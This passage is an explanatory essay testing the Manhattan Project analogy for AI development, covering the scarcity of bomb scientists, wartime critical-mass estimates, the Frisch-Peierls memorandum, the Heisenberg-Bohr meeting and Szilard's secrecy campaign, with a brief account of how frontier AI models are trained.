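# The Manhattan Project analogy for AI: scarce scientists and arms races

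## What is being compared?

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme, run with British help, that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It relied on a discovery barely three years old when the United States entered the war, and many of the scientists who understood it best were refugees from fascist Europe. Politicians, journalists and AI developers now often call work on artificial intelligence (AI) a second Manhattan Project. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, calls the comparison with nuclear weapons ubiquitous. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI.

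Writers compare AI to the atomic bomb in different ways. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) mostly compare the danger and the materials, likening AI chips to uranium. Others compare the people involved, as in *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, a December 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams that blames a new arms race on a "similarly small, single-minded clique of scientific elites". An arms race here means a competition in which each side builds a weapon faster because it expects the other to.

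The comparison of people bundles together four claims, which need separate tests.

1. Few people could build the bomb. On this view the project depended on key scientists, people whose knowledge it needed and could not quickly replace. The AI counterpart is a small group of researchers who know how to train the best models. The claim cannot mean that scientists were enough. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) recalls Oppenheimer telling Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". What it can mean is that scientists were a bottleneck, the input whose shortage sets the pace. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, has useful labels for this: "insight" for sudden progress by exceptional individuals, and "grind" for steady progress that money and ordinary labour can buy.
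2. Where those people lived decided who got the bomb. Germany drove many of them out, and Britain and the United States took them in. To test this, one has to ask whether Germany had the other ingredients (uranium, industry, political will) and failed for want of physicists. For AI, the parallel claim is that whichever country or company collects the talent wins.
3. Those people could have prevented the bomb by refusing to work on it. Small numbers would have made a refusal easier to organise. They would not have made it safe, because each physicist also had to believe that colleagues on the other side would refuse.
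4. Fear of the rival's scientists drove the race. This claim concerns beliefs, so it could be true even if the German physicists were nowhere near a bomb. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, lists "The enemy will build it" among the bomb-makers' reasons and finds their reasons strikingly close to what AI developers say today.

The claim about refusal depends on the claim about scarcity, because if thousands of people could have designed a bomb, a boycott by a dozen of them would have achieved little. But physicists could have been scarce and still had no realistic way to refuse. The claim about fear of a rival depends on neither scarcity nor refusal. Showing that the bomb's designers were scarce therefore establishes only one of the four claims.

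One common objection is that the US government started and ran the bomb project, while private companies lead in AI. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls the two undertakings "polar opposites" for this reason. The difference probably matters most when scientists refuse to take part. A physicist who left Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, had no rival American laboratory to join, whereas if an AI researcher resigns on principle, a competitor can hire someone else to do the same work. The difference matters much less for how many people had the necessary knowledge.

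### The physics, as far as the history needs it

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium atom, the nucleus can split into two lighter ones. This process, called fission, releases energy and a few neutrons. A single fission releases far too little energy to matter, but its neutrons can split more nuclei, which release more neutrons, and so on in a chain reaction.

Let $k$ be the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. After $n$ rounds, one fission has grown to $k^n$. If $k$ is below 1, the reaction dies out, and at exactly 1 it runs steadily, as in a reactor. At $k = 2$, eighty rounds turn one fission into about $10^{24}$, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Whether a chain reaction could sustain itself therefore depended on how many neutrons each fission released and how many of them were lost without causing another fission. *Nuclear Fission,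 1938-1942*, a chronology from the American Institute of Physics, records that three teams, one in Paris and two at Columbia University in New York, measured the number released in March 1939 and all found enough for a chain reaction.

The waste was the harder problem. Natural uranium is a mixture of two isotopes, forms of the same element that differ in mass. Only 0.7% is uranium-235, which neutrons split easily, especially slow ones. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which only fast neutrons can split and which absorbs many slower ones. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr worked out the isotopes' different roles in February 1939. Those differences leave two ways to keep a chain reaction going.

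One is to slow the neutrons down before the uranium-238 can absorb them. A moderator does this, because neutrons lose speed when they bounce off its light atoms. Fermi, Szilard and their student Herbert Anderson found at Columbia that spring that ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons, which left graphite and heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen) as the main candidates. Uranium plus a good moderator makes a reactor but not a useful bomb, because the heat of a slow-neutron reaction pushes the uranium apart before much of it has split. Ord notes that the American programme missed this for two years, until the British explained it.

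The other way is to remove the uranium-238. In nearly pure uranium-235, fast neutrons can keep the reaction going quickly enough for an explosion. Plutonium, the other fissile material in this history, also works. This artificial element forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron and then decays. Uranium-235 is chemically identical to uranium-238, so engineers had to sort the atoms by their tiny difference in mass, which took enormous plants. Plutonium is a different element, so chemists can separate it from uranium once someone has built a reactor to make it.

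A lump of fissile material also has to be big enough. Neutrons escape through the surface, and a small lump has a lot of surface for its volume. The critical mass is the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction under given conditions. Early estimates of it varied wildly, and a government's interest in a bomb could depend on the answer. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin published a figure of 44 tons, or 13 tons with a surrounding layer to reflect neutrons back. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, considered fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235 and got "something like a pound or two". Their figure was much too low. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kg of enriched uranium, though by Ord's account less than half of that would have sufficed. But the error hardly mattered in deciding whether to pursue a bomb, since an aircraft could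 still carry the amount actually needed, unlike Perrin's 44 tons.

An atomic bomb explodes only if its nuclear material comes together very fast. In the uranium bomb, an explosive charge fired one piece of uranium down a barrel into another. Plutonium starts reacting too early for that method, so the Los Alamos scientists surrounded a ball of it with explosives that squeezed it from all sides, a technique called implosion.

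### The people and the dates

Nine scientists recur throughout the story:

- Otto Hahn, a German chemist in Berlin, discovered fission in uranium with Fritz Strassmann.
- Fritz Strassmann, also a chemist, worked with Hahn at the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Chemistry. Their clue, as Linda Hall Library's *The Atomic Age* explains, was barium, a much lighter element that turned up in uranium after they had bombarded it with neutrons.
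- Lise Meitner, an Austrian-born physicist and Hahn's longtime colleague, had escaped Nazi persecution and was in Sweden when his results reached her. She saw that the nucleus had split.
- Otto Frisch, Meitner's nephew and a physicist, worked out the explanation with her, and later wrote with Peierls the secret memorandum that set the British programme going.
- Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933, five years before anyone knew of fission, and spent much of 1939 urging other physicists to keep quiet.
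- Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist who had moved to New York, had split uranium in 1934 without realising it. He led the building of the first working reactor.
- Frédéric Joliot-Curie led the Paris team, which published its neutron measurements against Szilard's wishes.
- Werner Heisenberg, a German theorist and Nobel laureate, was the most prominent physicist in the Uranverein, or "uranium club", the German wartime programme of fission research.
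- J. Robert Oppenheimer, an American theorist, directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed the bombs.

Hahn, a chemist, discovered fission but did not design a bomb. (The National Park Service wrongly lists him and Strassmann as physicists.) The distinction matters for any claim about scarcity, because knowing about fission was very different from being able to design a weapon. Once the news was out, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of one another, according to Ord. Getting from there to a weapon took more than six years.

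The dates below come mainly from AIP up to the end of 1941 and from the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events* after that. The entry on the German war office comes from Ord.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann discover fission in Berlin; Meitner and Frisch soon explain it |
| January 1939 | The Berlin results appear in print; Bohr and Fermi announce fission to physicists in Washington |
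| March–April 1939 | Teams in Paris and New York find enough neutrons for a chain reaction; the German war office starts a secret project |
| August–October 1939 | Albert Einstein signs a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard drafted; Germany invades Poland; the letter reaches Roosevelt, who sets up a uranium committee |
| February 1940 | Frisch and Peierls calculate that a bomb needs only a small amount of uranium-235 |
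| Early 1941 | Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley, California, identifies plutonium |
| July–October 1941 | A British committee code-named MAUD reports that a bomb is feasible; Roosevelt authorises planning for a full-scale effort |
| December 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor and the United States enters the war |
| August–September 1942 | The US Army creates the Manhattan Engineer District, and General Leslie Groves takes charge |
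| 2 December 1942 | Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction |
| 7 May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
| 16 July 1945 | Los Alamos scientists test a plutonium bomb in New Mexico |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States drops a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki |

The American effort was slow and poorly funded for most of its first three years. The uranium committee's first grant was $6,000, when Szilard expected to need $33,000 for graphite alone. AIP attributes the money and staff that came later to fear of a Nazi bomb, which fits the fourth claim. But Germany surrendered ten weeks before the first test, so that fear cannot explain why the work continued afterward.

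### Making a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or computer code as numbers, combines them with its own stored numbers, called weights, and produces a prediction. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are worthless. Training adjusts the weights to improve the predictions.

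Researchers first choose the model's structure and a method for training it. They try their ideas on small models, since a full-sized run costs too much to repeat often. Other staff collect and filter the data: web pages, books, code, and a growing amount of text that earlier models produced. Engineers write the software that splits the calculation across many thousands of specialised chips.

Then the long run begins. The model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next fragment. The training software compares this with the fragment that actually came next, computes an error $L$, and shifts each weight $w$ a little in the direction that reduces the error:

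$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. The software repeats this over trillions of fragments. A further stage of training turns the resulting text-predictor into something useful. People write or rate answers, automatic checkers mark solutions to mathematics and programming problems, and the software adjusts the weights again to make high-scoring answers more likely.

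Every stage uses compute, the computing power needed to train, run and experiment with models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, points out that even the leading companies have only enough compute to try some of their researchers' ideas. A researcher with a good sense of which experiments are worth running is therefore hard to replace, even with two very good researchers. If that is right, the shortage of chips is part of what makes the best researchers valuable, and measuring the scarcity of researchers also requires looking at compute.

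A trained AI model is a file of weights, and whoever copies the file has the model. But a government whose spy stole the plans for the plutonium bomb still had to build a reactor and extract plutonium. This difference limits the parallel that Hendrycks and colleagues draw between chips and uranium. Withholding chips can stop a rival from training its own model, much as withholding uranium could stop a rival from making a bomb. But a rival that has stolen the weights needs only enough chips to run the model.

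### What scholars have done with the comparison

A small academic literature now draws on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 such works. Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, ran keyword searches of two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, and followed up their reference lists. Hatz included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear case, but left out any that didn't engage seriously with a nuclear example or that made no recommendations.

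The 43 works fall into four problem areas:

- the early development of a transformative technology, and first attempts to control it
- international security and strategy, including deterrence between rival AI powers
- international institutions and agreements, often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities
- domestic safety regulation, with lessons from nuclear power plants and their liability rules

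The supply of scientists fits most naturally in the first area, since it has no category of its own. Hatz names only three studies there that examine the years between the discovery of fission and the first bomb test. More recent work tends to examine later periods, when treaties and inspectors already existed. Hatz finds that scholars mostly reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, but accept it for some military applications.

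Critics of the analogy usually point out that software is harder to detect than uranium, companies matter more, and experts disagree about the danger. Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison can still be useful for three reasons. First, analysts can use concepts from nuclear history, such as deterrence, to state precisely how the AI case differs. Second, they can draw warnings from that history, including from the differences. If nuclear inspection worked because uranium is physical and traceable, there is reason to doubt that the same inspection would work on software. Third, ambitious proposals become easier to discuss because statesmen in the 1940s seriously considered handing atomic energy to an international authority.

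This is a good defence of the analogy as a source of ideas. It gives much less support to the argument that because a few physicists could have stopped the bomb, a few researchers could stop AI. That is a prediction from one case to another, and it works only if the cases are alike in how many people have the knowledge, how fast others can learn it, and what else the work requires. Hatz's selection rules also favour the analogy somewhat, since they would have excluded from the 43 any study that looked at the nuclear case and had nothing to recommend for AI.

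## How many people could design an atomic bomb?

The number depends on the task. Physicists in several countries came up with some of the ideas behind the bomb within about a year of each other. One crucial idea came to very few people, and building the bomb took hundreds of thousands. It is therefore more useful to ask, for each task, who managed it and how many capable people missed it.

Ord divides the bomb into prerequisites and grades their difficulty, largely by how long each one took and how many of the five wartime programmes (American, British, German, Soviet and Japanese) failed at it. Almost every major power could meet an "easy" prerequisite in under a year, while a "hard" one took the best people in the world about a year of concerted effort. The grades are his own judgement and five programmes are a small sample, but comparing them gives better evidence than the American success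 alone, which can't show what would have stopped a weaker team.

### Common ideas and a rare one

Ord knows of only two people who thought of a neutron chain reaction before the discovery of fission: Szilard and, a year later, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau. Once Hahn's result was public, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer took about a week to think of it. Until then, even the best physicists had lacked a fact they needed, that uranium nuclei can split.

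The idea of using plutonium was almost as easy to come up with. Mark Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, traces it to several people who reached it independently, using a theory of fission that Bohr and the American physicist John Wheeler had published in 1939. Louis Turner at Princeton proposed it in 1940. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Germany proposed a neighbouring element, neptunium, that July, and his compatriot Fritz Houtermans proposed plutonium in 1941. Mark Chadwick also found, in a Cambridge archive, a December 1940 report in which the Cambridge physicists Egon Bretscher and Norman Feather explained the advantages of plutonium, which nobody had yet isolated, for a "super-explosive".

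Far fewer people saw that a uranium bomb would need fast neutrons. The American programme missed this for two years, even though it had Fermi and Szilard. According to Ord, the only teams that definitely worked it out were the British and the Soviets.

It is unclear whether the German programme ever considered a fast-neutron bomb. Ord thinks it did not, and *Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* (2025) adds that Heisenberg apparently made no bomb calculation until August 1945, when he was a prisoner in England. But *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016) mentions an anonymous report to German Army Ordnance in spring 1942 that put the critical mass between 10 and 100 kg. That range is about right for uranium-235 and fast neutrons, and is unlikely to have been reached by accident. Someone in Germany probably had the idea, but it seems not to have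 persuaded Heisenberg, who at various times mentioned critical masses from ten kilograms to several tons.

### Two refugees and a formula

Physicists published openly on critical size. According to Physics Today, three papers on the conditions for a chain reaction appeared in May and June 1939 alone. The first, by Perrin, gave a critical mass of 44 tons. Ord describes this as a figure for uranium-235, but Reed, in *Francis Perrin's 1939 Analysis of Uranium Criticality*, points out that Perrin was considering natural uranium oxide, which nobody could have made into a bomb.

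The German-born Peierls then worked out a better theory, which he published in late 1939. Reed, in *Rudolf Peierls’ 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication*, calls it the first detailed analysis of the problem. Peierls gave a formula but did not calculate a mass. He later recalled that for ordinary uranium the answer was on the order of tons, so he saw no connection with a weapon and no reason not to publish.

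Frisch had come to Birmingham in the summer of 1939, and the outbreak of war kept him there. The British authorities classed him and Peierls as enemy aliens and barred them from the secret radar work that many of their colleagues were doing. Mark Chadwick confirms that they could work on nuclear physics because officials thought it less sensitive. The exclusion wasn't complete, since Mark Oliphant, the Australian who led the radar research in Birmingham, used to give Peierls mathematical problems without saying what they were for. Even so, the rule left two very good physicists with time to think about uranium that many others didn't have.

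Early in 1940 Frisch asked what would happen if someone had a lump of pure uranium-235, and put his guesses into Peierls's formula. The size of the lump needed for a chain reaction depends on how far a neutron travels through the metal before it splits a nucleus, since most neutrons escape from a lump much smaller than that distance. If the nuclei split more readily, the distance is shorter and the lump can be smaller.

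Frisch calculated a critical mass of about 0.6 kg, while the modern value for a bare sphere is 46 kg. According to Mark Chadwick, the main mistake was using a figure about eight times too high for how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls seem to have taken it from a Paris measurement of something else. Because the mass of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, a radius about four times too small gave a mass nearly eighty times too small. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) nevertheless judges the analysis "fundamentally sound", which seems fair. Frisch and Peierls had identified the right material and the right kind of neutron, and anyone with better measurements could correct the number.

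Peierls later said, modestly, that he and Frisch were unusual only in asking about the critical size of pure uranium-235 and the effort needed to separate it. He said any competent nuclear physicist would have given much the same answers if asked.

The American record suggests that he was right. Physicists in the United States could read Peierls's formula and the paper by Bohr and Wheeler. They even had a useful measurement by Merle Tuve, a physicist in Washington, which Frisch and Peierls had apparently overlooked. Dozens of people could probably have done the calculation, but hardly anyone did. A count of qualified physicists doesn't reveal a shortage of people asking the right question, and that shortage can end quickly once somebody passes the question on.

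In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, written for the British government, Frisch and Peierls (1940) asked for strict secrecy because any rumour linking uranium separation to a bomb "may set a German scientist thinking along the right lines". They described the blast and the radiation, warned that the bomb would kill large numbers of civilians, and admitted that the critical size was uncertain. They wrote that separating a small amount of uranium-235 would settle the matter.

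The two theorists could see that a bomb was possible, but they were much less reliable about the industrial effort needed to make one. They thought separating the uranium isotopes might take only "several months" in the best case, in a plant that need not be big enough to attract attention, and at a cost that was "certainly not prohibitive". Separation actually took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget.

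### Why one calculation changed policy

The cost of a uranium bomb is roughly the amount of uranium-235 it needs multiplied by the cost of separating each kilogram. In 1939 nobody had a good figure for either. Bohr thought a bomb impossible "unless you turn the United States into one huge factory", and he would have been right if a bomb had needed tons of uranium-235. By Ord's account, the American plants at the end of the war were producing enough enriched uranium for one Hiroshima-type bomb every two months, which comes to a little under 400 kg a year. At that rate, a bomb that needed four tons would have taken ten years.

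| Date | Who made the estimate | Material | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1939 | Perrin | Natural uranium oxide | 44 tons; 13 with a reflecting layer |
| Early 1940 | Frisch and Peierls | Pure uranium-235 | About 0.6 kg ("a pound or two") |
| July 1941 | MAUD committee | Uranium-235 | About 10 kg |
| Modern value | | Pure uranium-235, bare sphere | 46 kg |

By February 1940 the physicist George Thomson, who ran the small British research effort on uranium, had decided that the work wasn't worth pursuing. The memorandum changed his mind. He led the committee later code-named MAUD, which first met that April. It included some of Britain's leading physicists, but at first not Frisch or Peierls. The rules barred them because they were refugees, so Thomson took them on as consultants, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*.

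One member was James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron. He realised from Tuve's measurement that Frisch and Peierls's critical mass must be too small. He also suspected that Tuve's number was too low, so he set up experiments at the Liverpool cyclotron, a particle accelerator, with Frisch among the experimenters. Producing a figure that a government could plan on took more people than the original idea had, and equipment that few universities owned.

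In July 1941 the MAUD Committee reported that a bomb was practicable and "likely to lead to decisive results in the war". It expected one within about two years, small enough for existing aircraft to carry. The Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report* gives the bomb's critical mass as 10 kg, while *The atomic bomb* (2026) gives 11 kg.

The committee badly underestimated the cost. It expected a plant making ten bombs a year to cost $20 million, but Ord calculates that the American uranium plants cost more than forty times that.

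Pearson (2024), in *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass*, writes that the memorandum opened the way to nuclear weapons through a "gross underestimate" of the critical mass. The error in cost also made the bomb look easier to build than it was. A correct insight and two lucky mistakes together changed policy. It's hard to say whether Britain would have gone ahead in 1940 had it known the true figures, a few dozen kilograms and nearly a billion dollars.

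The report still had to reach people who could act on it. The British sent their reports to Lyman Briggs, the head of the American uranium committee, and heard almost nothing back. In late August 1941 Oliphant flew to the United States, officially to discuss radar. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, he found that Briggs had locked the reports in his safe and not shown them to his committee. Oliphant met the committee and told its members to work on nothing but the bomb. He then went to see Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron, and James Conant and Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research.

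Bush had received a draft of the report in July and found it far more persuasive than the American study he had just read. In November a new report from the National Academy of Sciences (1941), whose "special objective" was an explosive reaction in uranium-235, agreed with the British. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the United States would have had a bomb during the war without the British programme. General Groves once called British help "helpful but not vital", but he also wrote that without Britain's continuing interest there would probably have been no bomb to drop on Hiroshima.

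### Turning the idea into a weapon

Knowing that a bomb was feasible still left a lot of physics to do. When Los Alamos opened in 1943, the numbers used to calculate critical mass were often uncertain by 25 to 50%. Mark Chadwick describes how the scientists took apart four university accelerators and rebuilt them in New Mexico to make better measurements. Their samples were tiny because almost no separated uranium or plutonium existed yet. By 1945 they had cut many of the uncertainties to between 5 and 10%. Until then, estimates of how much material the bombs needed kept changing, and the laboratory's morale rose and fell with them. The work took many skilled experimental physicists, but few of them were as hard to replace as the person who first asks the right question.

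Ord rates the uranium bomb as easy to design compared with the rest of the programme, but the plutonium bomb needed implosion, which was exceptionally difficult. He judges that implosion "probably wouldn't have been possible in time" without the mathematician John von Neumann, the physicist Edward Teller and the explosives chemist George Kistiakowsky.

This is the lowest reasonable estimate of the number of people who designed the bomb, and it should be treated with caution. Ord states it in a sentence without arguing for it, and no one can test who would have replaced von Neumann, Teller and Kistiakowsky. It also applies only to the plutonium bomb, which relied on implosion. Had implosion failed, the United States would still have had its uranium bomb in August 1945, though far fewer bombs afterwards. Shortly after the war, officials expected to make about six uranium bombs a year, against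 ten to twelve plutonium bombs. So if Ord is right, the three men greatly increased the number of bombs the United States could make, but it would have had a bomb by August 1945 without them.

### Everyone else

The project never took a census of its scientists. The usual figure of 6,000 to 10,000 is an informal estimate that the Atomic Heritage Foundation gave to Ord. The Foundation put a third to a half of them at Los Alamos, which would mean 2,000 to 5,000 scientists there. The top of that range looks too high. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) reads a chart of contractors' employees from the project's own personnel records as showing at most a couple of thousand people, including non-scientists, for Los Alamos and related work. The chart leaves out military staff, so it doesn't flatly contradict the Foundation's estimate, but the lower end of that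 estimate is easier to believe.

The records are much better for the workforce as a whole. Wellerstein found 125,310 employees at the peak in June 1944. Many stayed only briefly; at Hanford in Washington State, where the project made its plutonium, construction crews lost about 20% of their workers every month. Wellerstein estimates some 485,000 hires up to August 1945, assuming an average turnover of about 17% a month across the project. Some people may have been hired twice, so "about half a million" is better read as a count of hires than of individuals. If the estimate for scientists is roughly right, they made up one or two in every hundred.

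A site that replaces a fifth of its builders each month and still finishes on time doesn't depend on any particular builder. Los Alamos's theoretical work could not have been done with that much turnover.

Most of the money went where most of the people were. The American programme cost $1.83 billion up to August 1945, and Ord breaks it down as follows:

| Item | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mostly uranium enrichment) | 60% |
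| Hanford (plutonium production) | 20% |
| Los Alamos | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Special materials, heavy water, overhead, aircraft and training | 12% |

Los Alamos and other research together accounted for 8% of the Manhattan Project's spending. That includes equipment and all the theoretical and experimental science, so the scientists' pay was an even smaller share.

### Insight, grind and the small payroll

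Ord concludes from these figures that the scientists were a major input, even though hiring them cost little. There were very few to hire, and they were also needed for radar and other war work. Training an elite physicist takes longer than the six and a half years between the discovery of fission and the bomb, so more money could have hired another 10,000 builders but not another physicist of Fermi's ability.

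His terms "insight" and "grind" help here. Suppose, as a simplification, that a project needs both in fixed proportions. Let $I$ be the insight available and $i$ the amount that one month's progress requires, and let $G$ and $g$ be the same for grind. Then the pace is

$$P = \min\left(\frac{I}{i}, \frac{G}{g}\right)$$

and whichever is in shorter supply decides it. Say that insight is the scarcer and accounts for 8% of the budget. Halving the scientific staff would save 4% of the money and double the time to a bomb. So an input's share of the cost is a poor guide to whether it is the bottleneck. A better test is how much longer the work would take without some of it.

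In an ordinary market, a shortage of physicists would raise their salaries, because employers would bid against each other. But wartime physicists had in effect one employer, and many worked for it out of conviction, so their salaries probably didn't reflect how damaging it would have been to lose them.

The proportions of insight and grind weren't really fixed, and the Americans often used grind to make up for insight they lacked. They didn't know which way of separating uranium would work best, so they pursued several at once and built enormous plants. They gave up on the centrifuge, a spinning machine that separates isotopes by weight. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got it to work with fairly minor changes, and it turned out to be about fifty times as efficient as the other methods. A little more insight during the war might have made much of the construction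 unnecessary. It was harder to replace insight with grind, and no number of construction workers would have solved a problem like implosion.

The early years of the American programme suggest that scientists were not always the bottleneck. From 1939 to 1942 the United States had Fermi, Szilard, Lawrence and Oppenheimer, but it spent only $15 million. In the next three years it spent more than a hundred times as much and finished the bomb. Until 1942 the country was shorter of political commitment than of physicists, although this was partly because the insight about fast neutrons was missing. Once the commitment came, the pace depended first on building the plants and then on getting implosion to work.

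Some of the people who ended the delay did no design work. Oliphant, for example, carried a message. Ord suggests that the most important individual contributions may have been Oppenheimer's and Groves's management. Groves was an army engineer, so a list of the project's key scientists would omit him, even though he was one of the hardest people to replace.

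## Could a few physicists have agreed not to build it?

In *Brighter than a Thousand Suns* (1956), one of the first popular histories of the bomb, the journalist Robert Jungk attributes to Heisenberg the claim that in the summer of 1939 twelve people could still have prevented atomic bombs by mutual agreement. This is a second-hand report of something Heisenberg said after the war, so the exact number deserves little weight. In *Two Letters from Werner Heisenberg to Robert Jungk*, Heisenberg corrected details of the book as small as the name of an English novelist, but he neither repeated nor disputed the remark.

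Like any refusal, this one would have needed both scarcity and trust, and some of the twelve lived under Hitler.

### What Heisenberg said to Fermi and Bohr

Heisenberg had an opportunity to propose such an agreement when he visited the United States that summer. A photograph in Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* shows him in Ann Arbor, Michigan, with Fermi, one of the few people whose consent it would have needed. Jungk had written that Fermi brought up uranium when the two met at a colleague's home. Heisenberg replied that he remembered the meeting well but not any mention of uranium, and wondered whether he had repressed it out of fear. He added that he had not seriously considered that atomic weapons might play a part in the coming war. But AIP's *Fission Research* quotes him recalling that he said in 1939 that the war would be over long before anyone built an atom bomb.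 He did not suggest a pact to Fermi in either account.

It was also rather late for an agreement. In April 1939 three German physicists had written to their government about uranium. By his own later account, Bohr gave a public lecture in Birmingham that June about the effects of a uranium-235 bomb. In *Nuclear Fission*, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) studied how people reacted to the discovery of fission that year. They found that the possibility of a bomb was "common knowledge", but that nuclear physicists thought it too distant to examine carefully and expected the next generation to build any weapon. Physicists who believed that had little reason to promise not to build one.

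If Heisenberg ever came close to proposing a pact, it was in September 1941, when he visited Bohr in German-occupied Copenhagen. He told Jungk in 1957 that by the time of that visit the Uranverein had concluded that a bomb was possible but would take enormous resources, and that this gave physicists unusual influence. They could not have prevented a bomb that was easy to build. But because it was very difficult, governments depended on their physicists' advice about whether to try, and a physicist could honestly have answered that a bomb would probably come too late for the war.

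This is a better argument than the remark about twelve people because it could hold even if others had the knowledge. It requires only that governments listened to a few advisers who all said the same thing.

By Heisenberg's account, he asked Bohr in cautious hints whether all physicists might agree not to attempt a bomb, and Bohr thought it hopeless. Heisenberg also conceded that the idea had a serious flaw. The United States had new laboratories, several cyclotrons and many immigrant physicists, while Germany had driven out some of its best people. The Americans would therefore have given up far more if both sides had promised to hold back, and he wrote that the idea was indirectly "a proposition in favor of Hitler".

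Bohr remembered the conversation differently. After reading an extract from Heisenberg's letter in Jungk's book, he drafted a reply that he never sent (available online as *Bohr to Heisenberg 1956*, though it dates from 1957 or later). He wrote that Heisenberg had been sure of a German victory and had given him the impression that "everything was being done in Germany to develop atomic weapons". Bohr said he had kept quiet because the two men by then represented two sides in mortal combat. *Bohr Letters Clarify Mystery* (Physics Today, 2002) points out that Bohr's drafts contradict Heisenberg's claim that he had come to ask for help in arranging a voluntary abstention.

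Neither man's account is fully reliable. The Niels Bohr Archive's *Release of documents relating to 1941 Bohr-Heisenberg meeting* advises caution because Bohr wrote all his drafts at least sixteen years after the visit and repeatedly got its date wrong. Heisenberg was himself unsure that every point in his letter was accurate. In *New insights?* (2002), the physicist Klaus Gottstein defends Heisenberg by arguing that the two accounts are complementary. He may be right, since Heisenberg could easily have given Bohr the wrong impression by speaking only in hints.

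The historian David Cassidy is more sceptical in *A Historical Perspective on Copenhagen* (2000). He finds no wartime evidence that the morality of fission research particularly troubled Heisenberg, and thinks Heisenberg probably wanted Bohr to use his influence to stop Allied scientists from building a bomb that might fall on Germany. Heisenberg lived in a police state, so the lack of written evidence proves little. But Cassidy also notes that Heisenberg could have raised the question with Max Planck and Max von Laue, two senior physicists he trusted, and there is no sign that he did. After talking to Bohr, Heisenberg went home and carried on with his research. Cassidy's explanation seems more likely, though nobody else heard the conversation.

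Whatever Heisenberg intended, his visit did not reassure Niels Bohr. Bohr's son, Aage Bohr, recalled in *The War Years and the Prospects Raised by the Atomic Weapons* (1967) that it strengthened the impression in Copenhagen that Germany took the military uses of atomic energy seriously. Bohr and Heisenberg had been friends for almost twenty years. If they could not discuss a pact without one of them becoming more afraid of a German bomb, a dozen physicists in several countries would have found it even harder.

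### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Szilard did try to organise his colleagues, but to keep results from Germany, not to stop their research. He wanted physicists in friendly countries to go on working and send each other their manuscripts. That same summer he drafted Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart reconstructs the campaign from private papers and interviews.

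Szilard began trying to keep dangerous nuclear research secret years before fission was discovered. In 1934 he patented the neutron chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, warning that it could lead to explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. The next year he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. British physicists were unimpressed. They thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the versions he then had in mind, and they suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

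Katja Grace studied Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. The patent neither hid the idea nor brought it to the military's attention, and MIRI's *New report*, a summary of her findings, leaves open which of the two he intended.

When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Fermi at Columbia to keep further work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" He doubted that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction and thought the cautious course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume that a chain reaction would work and take precautions. *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002) quotes Szilard's later recollection that the two rarely disagreed about science but disagreed from the start about "principles of action".

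On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris. He explained that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, saying that he was working on fission but not mentioning secrecy. The French reasonably took Szilard's letter for a private initiative. When weeks passed without a cable, they published. Their note in *Nature* in mid-March reported that fission does release neutrons.

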